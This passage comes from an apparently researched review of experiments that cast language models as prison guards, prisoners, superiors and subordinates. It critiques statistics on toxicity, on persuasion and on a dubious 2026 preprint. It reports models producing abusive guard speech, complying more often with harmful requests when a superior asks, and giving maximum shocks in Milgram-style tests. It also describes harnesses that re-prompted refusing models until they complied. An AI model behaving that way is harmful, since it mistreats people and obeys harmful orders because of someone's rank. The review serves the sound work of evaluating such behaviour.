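The two versions differ most in their statistical results on persuasion. The 2024 analysis compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures, among prisoners who made a request. The odds were 9.3 times higher for yard time than for escape, and an abusive guard cut them by 76 to 78 per cent compared with a blank pair. Campedelli and colleagues' 2026 summary puts these figures at 35 times and 91 per cent. The 35 is probably a ratio of odds too, because if it were a ratio of success rates, escape would have to succeed less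 than 3 per cent of the time even if every request for yard time succeeded. GPT-4.1's guards may have treated the two requests much more differently than the older models' guards did. A change in the statistical model could also have produced the jump.

### Which personas made conversations toxic

Campedelli and colleagues used two automatic tools to score hostility. ToxiGen-RoBERTa estimates the probability that a message is toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool scores it for harassment and violence. A message counts as toxic if its score exceeds 0.5. Tools like these detect hostile wording and can miss a politely worded punishment. The three measures gave similar results. The guard was usually more hostile than the prisoner, and the prisoner's goal made almost no difference.

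The researchers used a linear regression to estimate how much each feature of a scenario changes the share of toxic messages. In the 2024 version, an abusive guard raises the share by 25.3 percentage points compared with a blank one, and a respectful guard lowers it by 12.4. A rebellious prisoner raises it by 10.2 points and a peaceful one by 2.6. The 2026 summary repeats the guard figures, rounded to 25 and 12.

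These four numbers cannot be read as separate effects, because a blank guard met only blank prisoners and every comparison with "blank" therefore changes both personas at once. Adding five points to both guard figures and subtracting five from both prisoner figures would fit the data exactly as well. Statistical software often handles this by choosing the solution with the smallest coefficients overall, which here makes the two guard figures add up to the same total as the two prisoner figures. The published totals match almost exactly (25.3 − 12.4 = 12.9, and 10.2 + 2.6 = 12.8), so the division between guard and prisoner probably comes from the software.

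The same problem undermines Campedelli and colleagues' suggestion that submissiveness may fuel abuse. They base it on the regression for the guard's messages alone, in which a peaceful prisoner raises toxicity by about 7 points relative to a blank prisoner. But the experiments never paired a blank prisoner with an abusive or respectful guard. The descriptive results support only the weaker claim that a peaceful prisoner did not soften an abusive guard.

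Comparisons that do not depend on the arbitrary division are still sound. With the same prisoner, an abusive guard's conversations have about 38 points more toxic messages than a respectful guard's. Adding the figures in pairs also shows where each pairing stands relative to the blank pair:

| Guard and prisoner | Toxic messages, relative to the blank pair |
|---|---|
| Abusive and rebellious | +35.5 points |
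| Abusive and peaceful | +27.9 points |
| Respectful and rebellious | −2.2 points |
| Respectful and peaceful | −9.8 points |

The 38-point gap is large, but it mostly measures how well a model follows instructions. The abusive guard's prompt includes an instruction to use humiliation "if needed", and the models did so. The gap is in the same direction as for Lovibond's human guards, but this is expected because developers train models to follow prompts.

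### Guards with no persona

The blank pair matters most for role conformity because neither model was instructed to be abusive. Campedelli and colleagues report that toxic and harassing messages still appeared, and they conclude that assigning the roles is enough to bring out anti-social behaviour.

In the table above, the share of toxic messages is about 10 points lower for the respectful guard with the peaceful prisoner than for the blank pair. A share can't be less than zero, so if the regression fits reasonably well, roughly one message in ten or more must have been toxic in the blank conversations. That is a lot of hostility from two agents with no instruction to be hostile. Still, the blank pair is much closer to the respectful pairings than to the abusive ones. On average, a model told only that it is a guard who must keep control behaves more like a guard told to be humane than one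 told to be merciless.

Toxicity varied more in blank conversations than in the others, especially when the prisoner failed to get what he wanted or never asked for it. This fits Shanahan and colleagues' view that a model given only a role could play many different kinds of guard, and that a persona would narrow the range.

The ranking of the models also changed. With an abusive guard, Orca2 produced less harassment than Llama3 and Command-r, but it could produce more when neither agent was assigned a personality and the prisoner's goal was to escape. Testing models only with abusive personas would therefore mislead anyone choosing a model for a job with authority, because the models that are harshest when told to be abusive are not always the harshest without that instruction.

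It is also unclear whether the blank guard was more hostile than the blank prisoner. In their overall comparison, Campedelli and colleagues write that the guard was always more toxic than the prisoner, except when a respectful guard faced a rebellious prisoner. In their message-by-message analysis, however, they list blank pairs among the cases where the guard's scores are not consistently higher than the prisoner's. The weakest of the four claims, that models behave differently as guards than as prisoners, is well supported when the guard has an abusive persona and less so when it has none. If the guard and prisoner are about equally rude, the cause might be their opposed goals or the many rude characters in prison fiction, and the guard's authority might have little effect.

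The blank guard's prompt still contains the goal of keeping control. Of the 80 blank conversations per model, half also include the warning that things may turn abusive, half include the statement about replicating the Stanford prison experiment, and only 20 include neither.

Campedelli and colleagues tested whether those two passages matter, and found a minor effect on toxicity and none on harassment. This is some evidence against the idea that models turn hostile because a prompt names the Stanford experiment. But the Stanford passage also contains the threat to stop the experiment if the agents behave indecently, which weakens that evidence. The name could make a model more abusive and the threat could make it less so, in which case the two effects could cancel out.

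### Hostility over nineteen messages

The model guards mostly did not become crueller over time, unlike the guards in the popular account of the Stanford prison experiment. In consistently hostile conversations, hostility either stayed level or peaked in the first few turns and then fell. It rose in only a minority of scenarios. High early hostility was clearest in Llama3 and Command-r, whose guards then either calmed down sharply or stayed just as hostile. Orca2's pattern was less regular, and its prisoner sometimes became more hostile as its guard became less hostile.

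Early agreement by the guard can't be the main reason for the falls in toxicity, because the pattern over time was much the same when the prisoner's goal was escape, which guards hardly ever granted. Agreement was more common when the goal was yard time. Prisoners who got it usually did so in the first third of the conversation, and toxicity was lower in those cases, where the guard had less reason to stay hostile. The guard's persona may also have faded as the transcript grew, which would make the guard milder without any change in how it responds to the prisoner.

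The third claim, escalation, therefore has no support here, and within a single conversation the evidence leans against it. It is less clear whether the same holds over longer periods. Nineteen messages are perhaps ten minutes of talk, about as long as a single early count at Stanford. A guard that begins harshly and softens within each conversation could still begin more harshly every day. The averages might also hide some conversations that escalated. And because a model wrote the prisoner's lines too, no two guards faced the same prisoner, which makes any trend in the guard's replies hard to interpret.

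### Whether the agents reacted to each other

Hostile people tend to provoke each other, and Campedelli and colleagues checked whether the agents did the same with a Granger test. The test asks whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. Let Yₜ be the prisoner's toxicity in message t and Xₜ₋₁ the guard's toxicity in the message before. The researchers first predict the prisoner's toxicity from his own previous message alone, and then add the guard's:

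Yₜ = α₀ + α₁Yₜ₋₁ + error

Yₜ = α₀ + α₁Yₜ₋₁ + γ₁Xₜ₋₁ + error

If the second equation predicts clearly better, the guard's hostility "Granger-causes" the prisoner's, which means only that it improves the prediction. The researchers measure this improvement as F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂) / RSS₂) × (T − k), where RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the two equations' sums of squared errors, T is the number of data points and k is the number of coefficients in the second equation, here three. They ran the test separately for each conversation and in both directions.

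Campedelli and colleagues found results significant at the 5 per cent level in no more than 25 per cent of conversations, even in the scenarios with the most positive results. They conclude that the agents do not react to each other and that personas drive anti-social behaviour.

The test was very unlikely to find a reaction even if there was one. A conversation with ten guard messages and nine prisoner messages yields eight or nine data points, so one agent's previous message must explain at least half of the remaining variation in the other's toxicity for the result to be significant. Pooling all the conversations into one analysis would have given thousands of data points. Even so, the best scenarios did better than chance, since only 5 per cent of conversations should pass by chance alone. With 40 conversations, the most that one model has in one scenario of persona and goal, 25 per cent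 would be ten, compared with two expected by chance. This may mean little because the test is unreliable on such short series, but it is not what one would expect if the agents ignored each other.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the prisoners did react. Prisoners who faced an abusive guard wrote more toxic messages than those who faced a respectful one. The prisoner never sees the guard's persona, so the persona can affect the prisoner's messages only through what the guard writes.

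Both results can be true because a Granger test relies on changes from one message to the next. Suppose a guard is insulting from the first line and the prisoner answers in kind throughout. Neither score changes much, so the guard's last message doesn't help predict the prisoner's next score, even though the guard's manner is the whole reason for the prisoner's. The null result means that the agents did not visibly follow changes in each other's scores, but the guard's abuse may still have affected the prisoner.

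### What a neutral role would have shown

Other writers have read the blank condition as proof that the role itself causes the toxicity. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking among simulated agents, describes the result as toxicity from the guard persona alone, with no instruction to harm, but does not mention the guard's goal of keeping control. In the 2026 interview, Campedelli himself says that roles and hierarchy alone can trigger negative outcomes.

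That is the second of the four claims, and the experiment can't establish it because every agent in it is a guard or a prisoner. No run has the same model pursue the same goals in other roles, such as a hotel manager and a guest who wants a late checkout. The prison roles would explain nothing if one message in ten were toxic in that conversation too. A rate near zero would make the case for a role effect much stronger, although the setting would have changed along with the role.

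A closer control would keep the prison's powers and goals and remove only the loaded words. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) does this in a game where a king and peasants draw on a shared resource. The researchers renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A" and left every rule and payoff unchanged. GPT-4o-mini still used up the resource within about a round, with the leader taking 98.3 per cent, and GPT-4o still sustained it for all twelve rounds. The labels made no measurable difference in either model, so the behaviour in that game came from the structure of power. However, there were only five runs per condition. The game's rules also define the king's power explicitly, whereas almost everything a guard can do in Campedelli and colleagues' prompts has to come from what the model associates with guards. Removing the word "guard" might therefore change much more in the prison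 than removing "king" did in the game.

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* describes the emergence of anti-social behaviour from roles alone as a parallel to the original Stanford experiment with people. Campedelli and colleagues were not trying to replicate human behaviour and never made that comparison. Stanford is also the wrong study to compare, because its guards were coached and so correspond to the model guard with the abusive persona. The model guard with no assigned persona is closer to the uncoached guards of the BBC study, but no one has scored those guards' speech with a toxicity classifier.

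These results are limited evidence about current systems because the models are old. Three of the four models kept in the analysis are small or mid-sized open models from 2024 or earlier, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, is from 2025. In a preprint posted in February 2026, Westover puts newer models in the same two roles. Westover's abstract states that no studies had examined whether models change their behaviour when assigned positions of authority, although the first version of "I Want to Break Free!" had been public for sixteen months.

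## A 2026 preprint reporting large role effects in frontier models

Westover's preprint would be the most extensive evidence on the prison question if its figures were reliable. It follows each guard through 36 encounters instead of a single conversation. But it reports collecting data from two of its four models before those models were public, and its main effect sizes do not follow from the means printed beside them. The design also gives the guards several reasons to be harsh besides their role.

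### Fourteen days of scripted encounters

The four models are OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model played 120 guards and 120 prisoners, for a total of 960 combinations of model, role and persona. Each combination went through 36 episodes over 14 simulated days, or 34,560 episodes in total.

An episode is a short written scene followed by a question. In the published example for a guard, it is seven in the morning on the sixth day. Prisoner #417 mocked the rules at a meal the day before, and now he is "intentionally slow to stand and smirks when you approach" while other prisoners watch. The question is what the guard does and says. The model's replies stay in the context for later episodes, but Westover describes no step that passes a guard's reply to a prisoner, so guards and prisoners appear to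 have answered separate scripts without speaking to each other.

Westover scored the replies on the Guard Behavioral Severity Scale, a 0-to-10 scale created for the study. "Please stand for count" scores 0–2, "I need you to comply now" scores 3–4, and a threat to take away yard privileges scores 5–6. Insults, explicit threats of isolation and calling prisoners only by their numbers score 7–8, and humiliation and verbal abuse score 9–10.

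Two research assistants independently scored a random fifth of the episodes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.74. A classifier trained on their scores rated the other four-fifths. The abstract's statement that all episodes were independently double-coded is therefore wrong for most of them.

### The reported results

| Model | Guards' mean severity (SD) | Prisoners' mean severity (SD) | Reported d | Prisoners' compliance |
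|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.84 (1.27) | 3.12 (0.89) | 2.89 | 68% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 5.92 (1.09) | 3.01 (0.85) | 2.34 | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.71 (1.31) | 3.18 (0.93) | 2.76 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.09 (1.26) | 2.97 (0.87) | 3.12 | 72% |

Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation (SD). Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Values between 2.34 and 3.12 are roughly three to four times that, and would mean that the guards' and prisoners' scores hardly overlapped.

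Guards with more authoritarian personas were harsher. Each additional standard deviation of authoritarianism was associated with severity 0.45 to 0.51 standard deviations higher in three of the models, and 0.29 higher in Claude. Authoritarian guards also became harsh sooner. Among the most authoritarian quarter of each model's guards, the median time to a first score of 7 or more was between 3.8 and 6.8 days, depending on the model, compared with 7.9 to 11.2 days among the least authoritarian quarter.

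Prisoners complied less with harsher guards. Each extra point of guard severity lowered the odds of compliance by 13 per cent, which would take the overall compliance rate from 69 per cent to about 66. Westover interprets this as reactance, the resistance people show to authority they consider illegitimate. But the published example of a prisoner's prompt tells the model that it is "frustrated with the arbitrary exercise of authority", so at least some of the resistance comes from the script. If the guards and prisoners never interacted, it is also unclear which guard's severity score belongs to which prisoner's reply.

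### Two models that were not yet public

Westover reports collecting all the data between 1 September and 15 October 2025. The work on GPT-5.1 ran from 1 to 14 September and the work on Gemini 3 Pro from 15 to 28 September. Both used the companies' official APIs, which let programs send text to a model.

OpenAI began releasing GPT‑5.1 to paying ChatGPT users on 12 November and planned API access for later that week, according to its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025). Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) announced Gemini 3 on 18 November in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, where Pichai wrote that developers would get it that day. The reported data collection therefore ended about eight weeks before the release of GPT‑5.1 and seven weeks before that of Gemini 3 Pro. Even the final repairs to faulty replies, in mid-October, came four weeks before the first of these releases.

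Early access would explain the gap, but Westover does not mention having it. The dates could also be wrong, or the replies could have come from earlier models such as GPT-5. Wrong dates would do little harm to the results, but if the model names are wrong, half of the study describes systems other than the ones it names. The article does not include enough information to tell which happened.

### The effect sizes do not follow from the means

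Anyone can recalculate d from the published means and standard deviations. For GPT-5.1, with equal numbers of guard and prisoner episodes:

pooled SD = √((1.27² + 0.89²) / 2) = 1.10

d = (6.84 − 3.12) / 1.10 = 3.39

Westover reports 2.89, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.78 to 3.00 that excludes the recalculated value. The t statistic, which measures how large a difference is relative to its uncertainty, disagrees even more. With n = 4,320 episodes in each role:

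t = d × √(n / 2) = 3.39 × 46.5 = 158

The reported t is 58.42. One can also work backwards from that number, and a t of 58.42 with this many episodes implies a d of only 1.26. The article thus supports three different effect sizes for the same comparison. The other models show the same pattern:

| Model | d reported | d from the means | t reported | t from the means | d implied by the reported t |
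|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.89 | 3.39 | 58.42 | 158 | 1.26 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2.34 | 2.98 | 52.17 | 138 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.76 | 3.11 | 56.28 | 144 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.12 | 3.81 | 63.89 | 177 | 1.37 |

Rounding is far too small to explain these gaps. Some researchers divide by one group's standard deviation instead of the pooled one, but using the guards' alone gives 2.93, 2.67, 2.69 and 3.27, which don't match either. A separate problem is that Westover's test treats every episode as independent, although 36 come from each simulated person. This doesn't explain the mismatch, because the recalculation makes the same assumption.

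Not all of the errors inflate the result. If the means and standard deviations are right, Westover understates the effect. The means are at least consistent with each other, since averaging those of the four models gives the pooled means that the article reports, 6.64 for guards and 3.07 for prisoners. But without the underlying scores, there is no good reason to trust the means more than the t values.

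Similar problems affect the secondary results:

- Guards once had to choose a prisoner for a more comfortable cell. Westover reports that authoritarian guards chose unfairly more often, with a chi-square of 7.24 and p = 0.027. The published counts give a chi-square of 4.87 and p = 0.09, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A comparison of only the most and least authoritarian guards would be significant (p = 0.03), but that is a different test.
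- The abstract states that authoritarian guards became severe 3.8 days earlier, which is the difference between pooled medians of 4.1 and 7.9 days. The second of these can't be right. It equals DeepSeek-V3's median for the least authoritarian guards, and the medians of the other three models are all later, so the median for all four together must be later too.
- In the analysis of change over time, the variance left unexplained for GPT-5.1's guards is 1.99 (0.85 between guards and 1.14 within them). The total variance of their scores is only 1.61 (1.27 squared). An analysis cannot leave more variance unexplained than there was to begin with, and the same thing happens with the other three models.
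- The article describes 480 unique personas. That number fits if each model had its own 120 personas and used them in both roles. But Westover also correlates the scores of the same 120 guard personas across all four models, which requires the models to share them.

Any one of these might be a slip in preparing the manuscript, but together they mean that readers can't rely on the article's numbers without recalculating them, and the article doesn't give enough information to recalculate most of them.

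### A mean near 7 and a long wait for the first 7

The timing results are also hard to reconcile with the averages. GPT-5.1's guards had a mean severity of 6.84. If their scores varied around that mean without any trend, nearly half of the replies would score 7 or more, and most guards would have given such a reply on the first day. But the reported median time to a first score of 7 or more is 4.2 days for the most authoritarian guards and 8.1 days for the least. At 36 episodes in 14 days, that would be about the eleventh and the twenty-first episode.

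The problem remains even when personas differ. Westover's regression implies an average score of about 6.1 for the least authoritarian quarter of GPT-5.1's guards and about 7.6 for the most authoritarian quarter. Each guard's scores varied around their average with a standard deviation of about 1. A guard averaging 6.1 would therefore score 7 or more in roughly one reply in six, and half of such guards would have done so by their fourth reply, on the second day. Most guards averaging 7.6 would do so in their first reply.

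A steep rise in severity could explain why the average is high even though the first 7 comes late. A guard who averages 7.6 over 36 episodes but stays at 6 or below for the first ten must average at least 8.2 over the remaining 26. A jump of that size would by itself account for all the variation within guards that Westover reports for GPT-5.1, leaving almost no room for other variation between replies. These rough calculations assume bell-shaped distributions. The article has no table of mean severity for each day, which would show whether such a rise occurred.

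Even if the medians are correct, the script could have produced them. Westover schedules scenes in which prisoners break the rules or defy the guard, first on day 4 and then on days 6, 9, 12 and 14. In three of the models, the most authoritarian guards first score a 7 at a median of around day 4. These guards may have been just as ready to threaten prisoners on the first day but had less cause. If so, their scores would not show escalation, because the prisoners' behavior changed at about the same time.

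Westover's other evidence of escalation is that a guard's severity in one episode predicts its severity in the next, with coefficients between 0.54 and 0.61, but this shows only that severity persists, not that it increases.

### Other reasons for the guards to be harsh

Even if the averages are right and the guards' typical replies did contain threats, that would not show that the role caused them.

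The guards and prisoners faced different scenes. In the published examples, the guard meets a prisoner who smirks and deliberately defies him. In the matching scene, the prisoner stood up, but more slowly than the guard demanded, and had merely "questioned whether a minor rule made sense" the day before. The same conduct is clearly provocative in the guard's scene but looks innocent in the prisoner's, so a difference between their replies combines the effect of the role with the effect of the story.

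The script also stays the same however the guard behaved earlier. A guard who treated #417 kindly on the fifth day still reads that #417 mocked the rules at that day's meal. In the prisoner's script, the guard has already "responded harshly". A gentle approach therefore never calms anyone, and a model that tracks the story might reasonably predict that it will fail.

Every guard's persona includes a sentence about authoritarianism. One of the two published examples is a 22-year-old criminal justice student who believes that "deviance should be punished firmly", and the other is a sociology student who favours rehabilitation. Telling a model to stay in character as someone who believes in firm punishment is close to telling it to be severe, even though, as Westover writes, the models received no explicit instructions about severity. The effect of authoritarianism thus resembles the gap between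 abusive and respectful guards in Campedelli and colleagues' study, and mostly shows that models follow their prompts. Because every guard had a persona, Westover cannot say how a model behaves when told only that it is a guard.

The scale also contributes to the guards' harshness scores. The prompts identify the prisoner only as #417, so a guard has no name to call him, and "referring to prisoners by numbers only" is one of the criteria for a score of 7–8. A polite "417, please stand" could in principle score as high as a threat of isolation, though the assistants may have been lenient about this. The same scale rates the prisoners, who score low partly because they cannot impose penalties.

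Westover also reports that dehumanizing language accounts for 52 per cent of the link between authoritarianism and severity, and treats such language as a cause of harsher behaviour. But dehumanizing language itself earns high scores on the severity scale, so the two measures would be strongly related even if the language affected nothing else the guard did.

Finally, the software regenerated replies that left the character or did not answer the prompt. Including a few that a later review flagged, this affected 1,137 episodes, or 3.3 per cent. A model that declined to play along would have been asked again until it did, so the procedure removes refusal as a possible outcome, and refusal is one of the things a safety researcher would most want to count. The effect on the averages is small. Even if all 1,137 replies had come from guards and scored zero, the guards' pooled mean would fall only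 from 6.64 to 6.20. Westover states in one place that all the failed episodes were regenerated and in another that some of Claude's could not be.

Westover acknowledges some of this in the discussion section, noting that the order to "stay in character" may have permitted behaviour that models would not show in real use, and that their training text may contain extreme stories about guards and prisoners. These cautions are sensible but hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion that the effects reveal "fundamental challenges for AI safety".

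### The claim about Claude's safety training

Claude's guards were the mildest of the four models', and their severity depended least on how authoritarian the persona was. Westover attributes 26 per cent of this weaker dependence to Claude's narrower range of scores and 74 per cent to "active safety training".

Westover estimated how strong the link would be if Claude's scores varied as much as those of the other models, and credited the rest of the gap to safety training. But the models differ in many other ways, including their training text, and no experiment compared Claude with and without its safety training. The article also contains two versions of the calculation. One uses 0.41 as the other models' average coefficient and gives 42 and 58 per cent, while the other uses 0.48 and gives 26 and 74 per cent. The coefficients in the article's table (0.48, 0.45 and 0.51) support 0.48, but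 the article still includes the earlier version.

### The human benchmark and the references

Westover concludes that the role effect is larger in models than in people, and gives a typical d of 1.2 to 1.8 for people. Westover attributes this range to Haslam and Reicher's 2012 essay on conformity but does not name the individual studies, the behaviour measured or the calculation behind the figures. The range is not a reliable benchmark until someone traces it to particular experiments.

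The comparison would fail even if the range were sound. Westover devised the scale for this study, so no human guard has been scored on it, and d values from different measures cannot be compared directly. The conclusion also depends on which of the article's numbers are correct, because the reported t values imply effects of 1.1 to 1.4, which would be no larger than the supposed human ones.

Other claims about the human research are inaccurate. Westover justifies the threshold of 7 by writing that most of the Stanford guards were substantially aggressive within the first week, but Haney and his co-authors reported that a third or more became far more aggressive than expected. The article also cites Carnahan and McFarland's study as a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, but it was an experiment with two newspaper advertisements.

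Five entries in the reference list have "xxxxx" in place of the digits that identify a paper. A reference cited to support giving models personas has a title about solving differential equations. For prison research, Westover cites a 1995 paper by Lovibond and Lovibond that compares questionnaires on depression and anxiety. The Australian prison experiment of 1979 was reported in a different publication. These problems suggest that nobody checked the manuscript closely before posting it, though they don't show that the experiment went wrong.

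Westover describes the study as pre-registered, meaning that the hypotheses and analyses were recorded before data collection began. The article does not name a registry, link to a record or include registration in its otherwise detailed timeline. It refers readers to supplementary files on Preprints.org for some of the checks, but does not link to the models' replies or their scores. In early March 2026, about two weeks after the preprint appeared, no revised version had been posted, and Sciety, a website that collects public reviews of preprints, listed no reviews of the article.

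### What the preprint can be used for

The preprint's figures are too doubtful to use as estimates of anything, including the size of the role effect, the ranking of the four models and the number of days before a guard turns severe. Averaging them with Campedelli and colleagues' results would not help, because the figures may not describe the named models at all, and a larger sample cannot fix that.

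Models plausibly produce harsher text as guards than as prisoners under prompts like these. Campedelli and colleagues found much the same when the guard's persona was abusive, and an authoritarian guard facing a smirking prisoner is a similar setup. But this would be a reasonable guess without the preprint, which adds little to it.

Following the same simulated guard through dozens of encounters is still worth doing, since Campedelli and colleagues' conversations were too short to show slow changes. Sharing the API logs and severity scores would take little work and could remove much of the uncertainty about this attempt. The logs would normally show which model produced each reply and when, and anyone could use the 34,560 scores to recalculate d, t and the average for each day in a few minutes.

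## What models do in other unequal roles

Prison is an extreme case of unequal power, and researchers have also put models in milder ones, such as a teacher talking to a principal. Most of this work concerns the weaker party, or someone who does harm under orders. It is therefore more relevant to models playing prisoners, or guards under a warden's orders, than to models playing guards who act on their own.

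### Principals, teachers and harmful requests

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) used 14 pairs of jobs in which one person outranks the other, including principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, and police captain and lieutenant. They gave each model a persona from a large public collection, such as a middle school teacher who likes teaching maths in creative ways. Such personas contain no instruction to be domineering or meek, so this is a cleaner test of the role than Westover's. Human annotators saw a difference in status in 96.5 per cent of the persona pairs they checked.

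In one experiment, a model sent its partner a request that a well-behaved model should refuse. The requests came from an existing safety dataset, and not all were serious (one was "Tell me a dirty joke"). In another experiment, a model tried to persuade its partner to give up an opinion. Each figure below is the percentage of conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the partner had complied or been persuaded.

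| Model | Complied when the subordinate asked | Complied when the superior asked | Persuaded by the subordinate | Persuaded by the superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 9.0 | 20.5 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 30.9 |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4 | 8.7 | 18.3 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 19.5 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 18.2 |

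All six models complied more often with requests from a superior than with requests from a subordinate. The gaps were only 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, since the models refused about nine in ten requests from either, but superiors' requests succeeded 1.3 to 1.6 times as often.

The comparison reverses both roles at once, from a principal asking a teacher to a teacher asking a principal, so the gap could arise because playing a teacher makes a model more compliant or because playing a principal makes it less compliant. Having one teacher ask another would help to separate these explanations. Vijjini and colleagues generated conversations between equals, but used them only to study style of speech.

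The use of GPT-5 as the judge is another weak point. Human annotators who checked a sample disagreed with about one in five of its verdicts, a high error rate when only 5 to 12 per cent of conversations count as compliant. Errors unrelated to status would shrink a real gap in compliance but could not create one. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, unless GPT-5 was more likely to label a conversation compliant when a subordinate was speaking.

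Vijjini and colleagues also conclude that status affects larger models less. Their Mistral results support this, because the compliance gap is 3.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and disappears in the 24-billion-parameter one. The Llama results are less clear. In the main results, the persuasion gap is only 1.6 points for the larger Llama, against 6.1 for the smaller one. But in the appendix's turn-by-turn results, the larger model's gap is between 5.2 and 5.6 points, almost as large as the smaller model's.

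The subordinates gave way more often, but their style of speech was not clearly more deferential. People of lower status tend to match their partner's use of small words such as articles and prepositions. The model subordinates did this slightly more than the superiors in most cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. A news summary by Shafaqna nevertheless reports that lower-status models spoke more deferentially. Pronouns followed the human pattern in four of the six models. As a superior, GPT-4.1 used "I" and similar words less (1.66 per cent of its words, against 2.32 as a subordinate) and "we" and similar words more (3.66 against 2.94). Neither measure would detect apologies or pleading, which matter more for a model playing a prisoner.

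The status gap did not grow as the conversations went on. Between turn 5 and turn 15, GPT-5's compliance rate fell from 7.6 to 7.1 per cent for superiors' requests and from 5.4 to 5.0 per cent for subordinates' requests.

An explicit instruction had a much larger effect than status, at least in GPT-5. When the prompt defined harmful compliance and asked the model to avoid it, GPT-5 complied with only 0.3 per cent of superiors' requests and 0.2 per cent of subordinates'. Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 6.8 and 5.3 per cent, respectively. The instruction describes the requested actions as possibly "unsafe, unethical, or otherwise harmful", so GPT-5 may have refused because of that reminder, not because rank no longer affected its responses.

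Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that models "are simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The researchers compared models trained to imitate good answers with versions that were then also trained on people's preferences, and the effect of status differed little between them. This suggests that preference training doesn't cause the effect. To trace it to the original training text, the researchers would also have needed to test models before either stage of training.

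### Rank and expertise

A subordinate may give way because the other person has power or because the other person probably knows better. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, shows how hard it is to tell these two reasons apart. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. Barkett introduced one copy as "senior expert and team leader" and the other as "junior trainee". The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials and the senior in 24 per cent.

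Barkett then paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The weaker model deferred in about three-quarters of trials, whether it was labelled senior or junior. The stronger model deferred in around 75 per cent of trials as the junior but only 37 per cent as the senior.

Moving towards an expert's opinion is sensible and need not involve submission. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), which concerns models working as auditors, goes further and argues that all influence on a model must be informational. On this view, a model has nothing to gain or lose, so it can treat another party's view as evidence but cannot be swayed by approval or punishment, which psychologists call normative influence. This seems too strong, because a model that learned from stories in which frightened people obey could reproduce their obedience without having anything to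 fear.

The distinction between power and expertise limits what we can learn about prisons from Barkett's result. A guard has power over a prisoner but no special knowledge of, say, whether the prisoner slept badly. A closer test would give one model a title that implies rank but not expertise and see whether its partner still defers.

### Milgram's shocks

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1963 study, an experimenter told 40 men acting as "teachers" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, which the men did not know were fake. All of them went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65 per cent) went to the maximum of 450, according to the summary in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

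The first well-known version of Milgram's experiment with a language model came close to the human result. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated 100 participants with a version of GPT-3, building up a written record of the session one shock at a time. Seventy-five went to the end, compared with 65 per cent of Milgram's participants, a difference well within chance for samples this small (z is about 1.2). The researchers added a new scenario with a different setting because the model's training data probably included accounts of Milgram's experiment.

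A matching total does not show that a model obeys for the same reasons as people. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving the teacher a personality. In a human study from 2015, agreeable and conscientious people had given stronger shocks. Zakazov and colleagues ran the procedure 50 times for each personality with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. In all three, the most agreeable teachers withdrew earlier, the opposite of the human pattern, and conscientiousness made no significant difference. The effect of agreeableness was strongest in GPT-4o, whose most agreeable teachers all withdrew before 315 volts, the point at which the learner stops answering and pounds on the wall. The models appear to have treated "agreeable" as meaning "good", whereas in people the trait also includes a reluctance to cause a confrontation.

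The same word in a persona can have opposite effects on a model in different tasks. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran Asch's conformity experiment on language models. When the prompt named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 0.4 per cent of trials with no persona, and in 46.2 per cent with a persona described as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. An agreeable Llama was thus more likely to go along with a wrong answer but less likely to go along with electric shocks. The mention of harmony comes close to an instruction to agree with the group, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat "agreeable" as a general setting for submissiveness. For example, a "peaceful" prisoner might obey at a count but refuse to inform on a cellmate.

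When assigned no personality, the three models in the shock experiment also differed. DeepSeek-V3 resembled Milgram's participants and rarely stopped before 315 volts, while some GPT-4o and Llama teachers stopped well before that. Zakazov and colleagues dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the comparison because it kept replying that it could not pretend.

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026), the largest recent version, tested 11 open models in eight conditions, with 30 trials per model in each, or 2,640 trials in all. It reports that most of the models reached or came close to the final shock before refusing, though behaviour varied considerably. Some models expressed distress and carried on. But the experiment has a related problem. Models sometimes refused without using the required response format, and the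 software then prompted them again and obtained compliance, according to an outside summary by The Brief, *Do AI chatbots obey harmful orders under pressure?* (2026).

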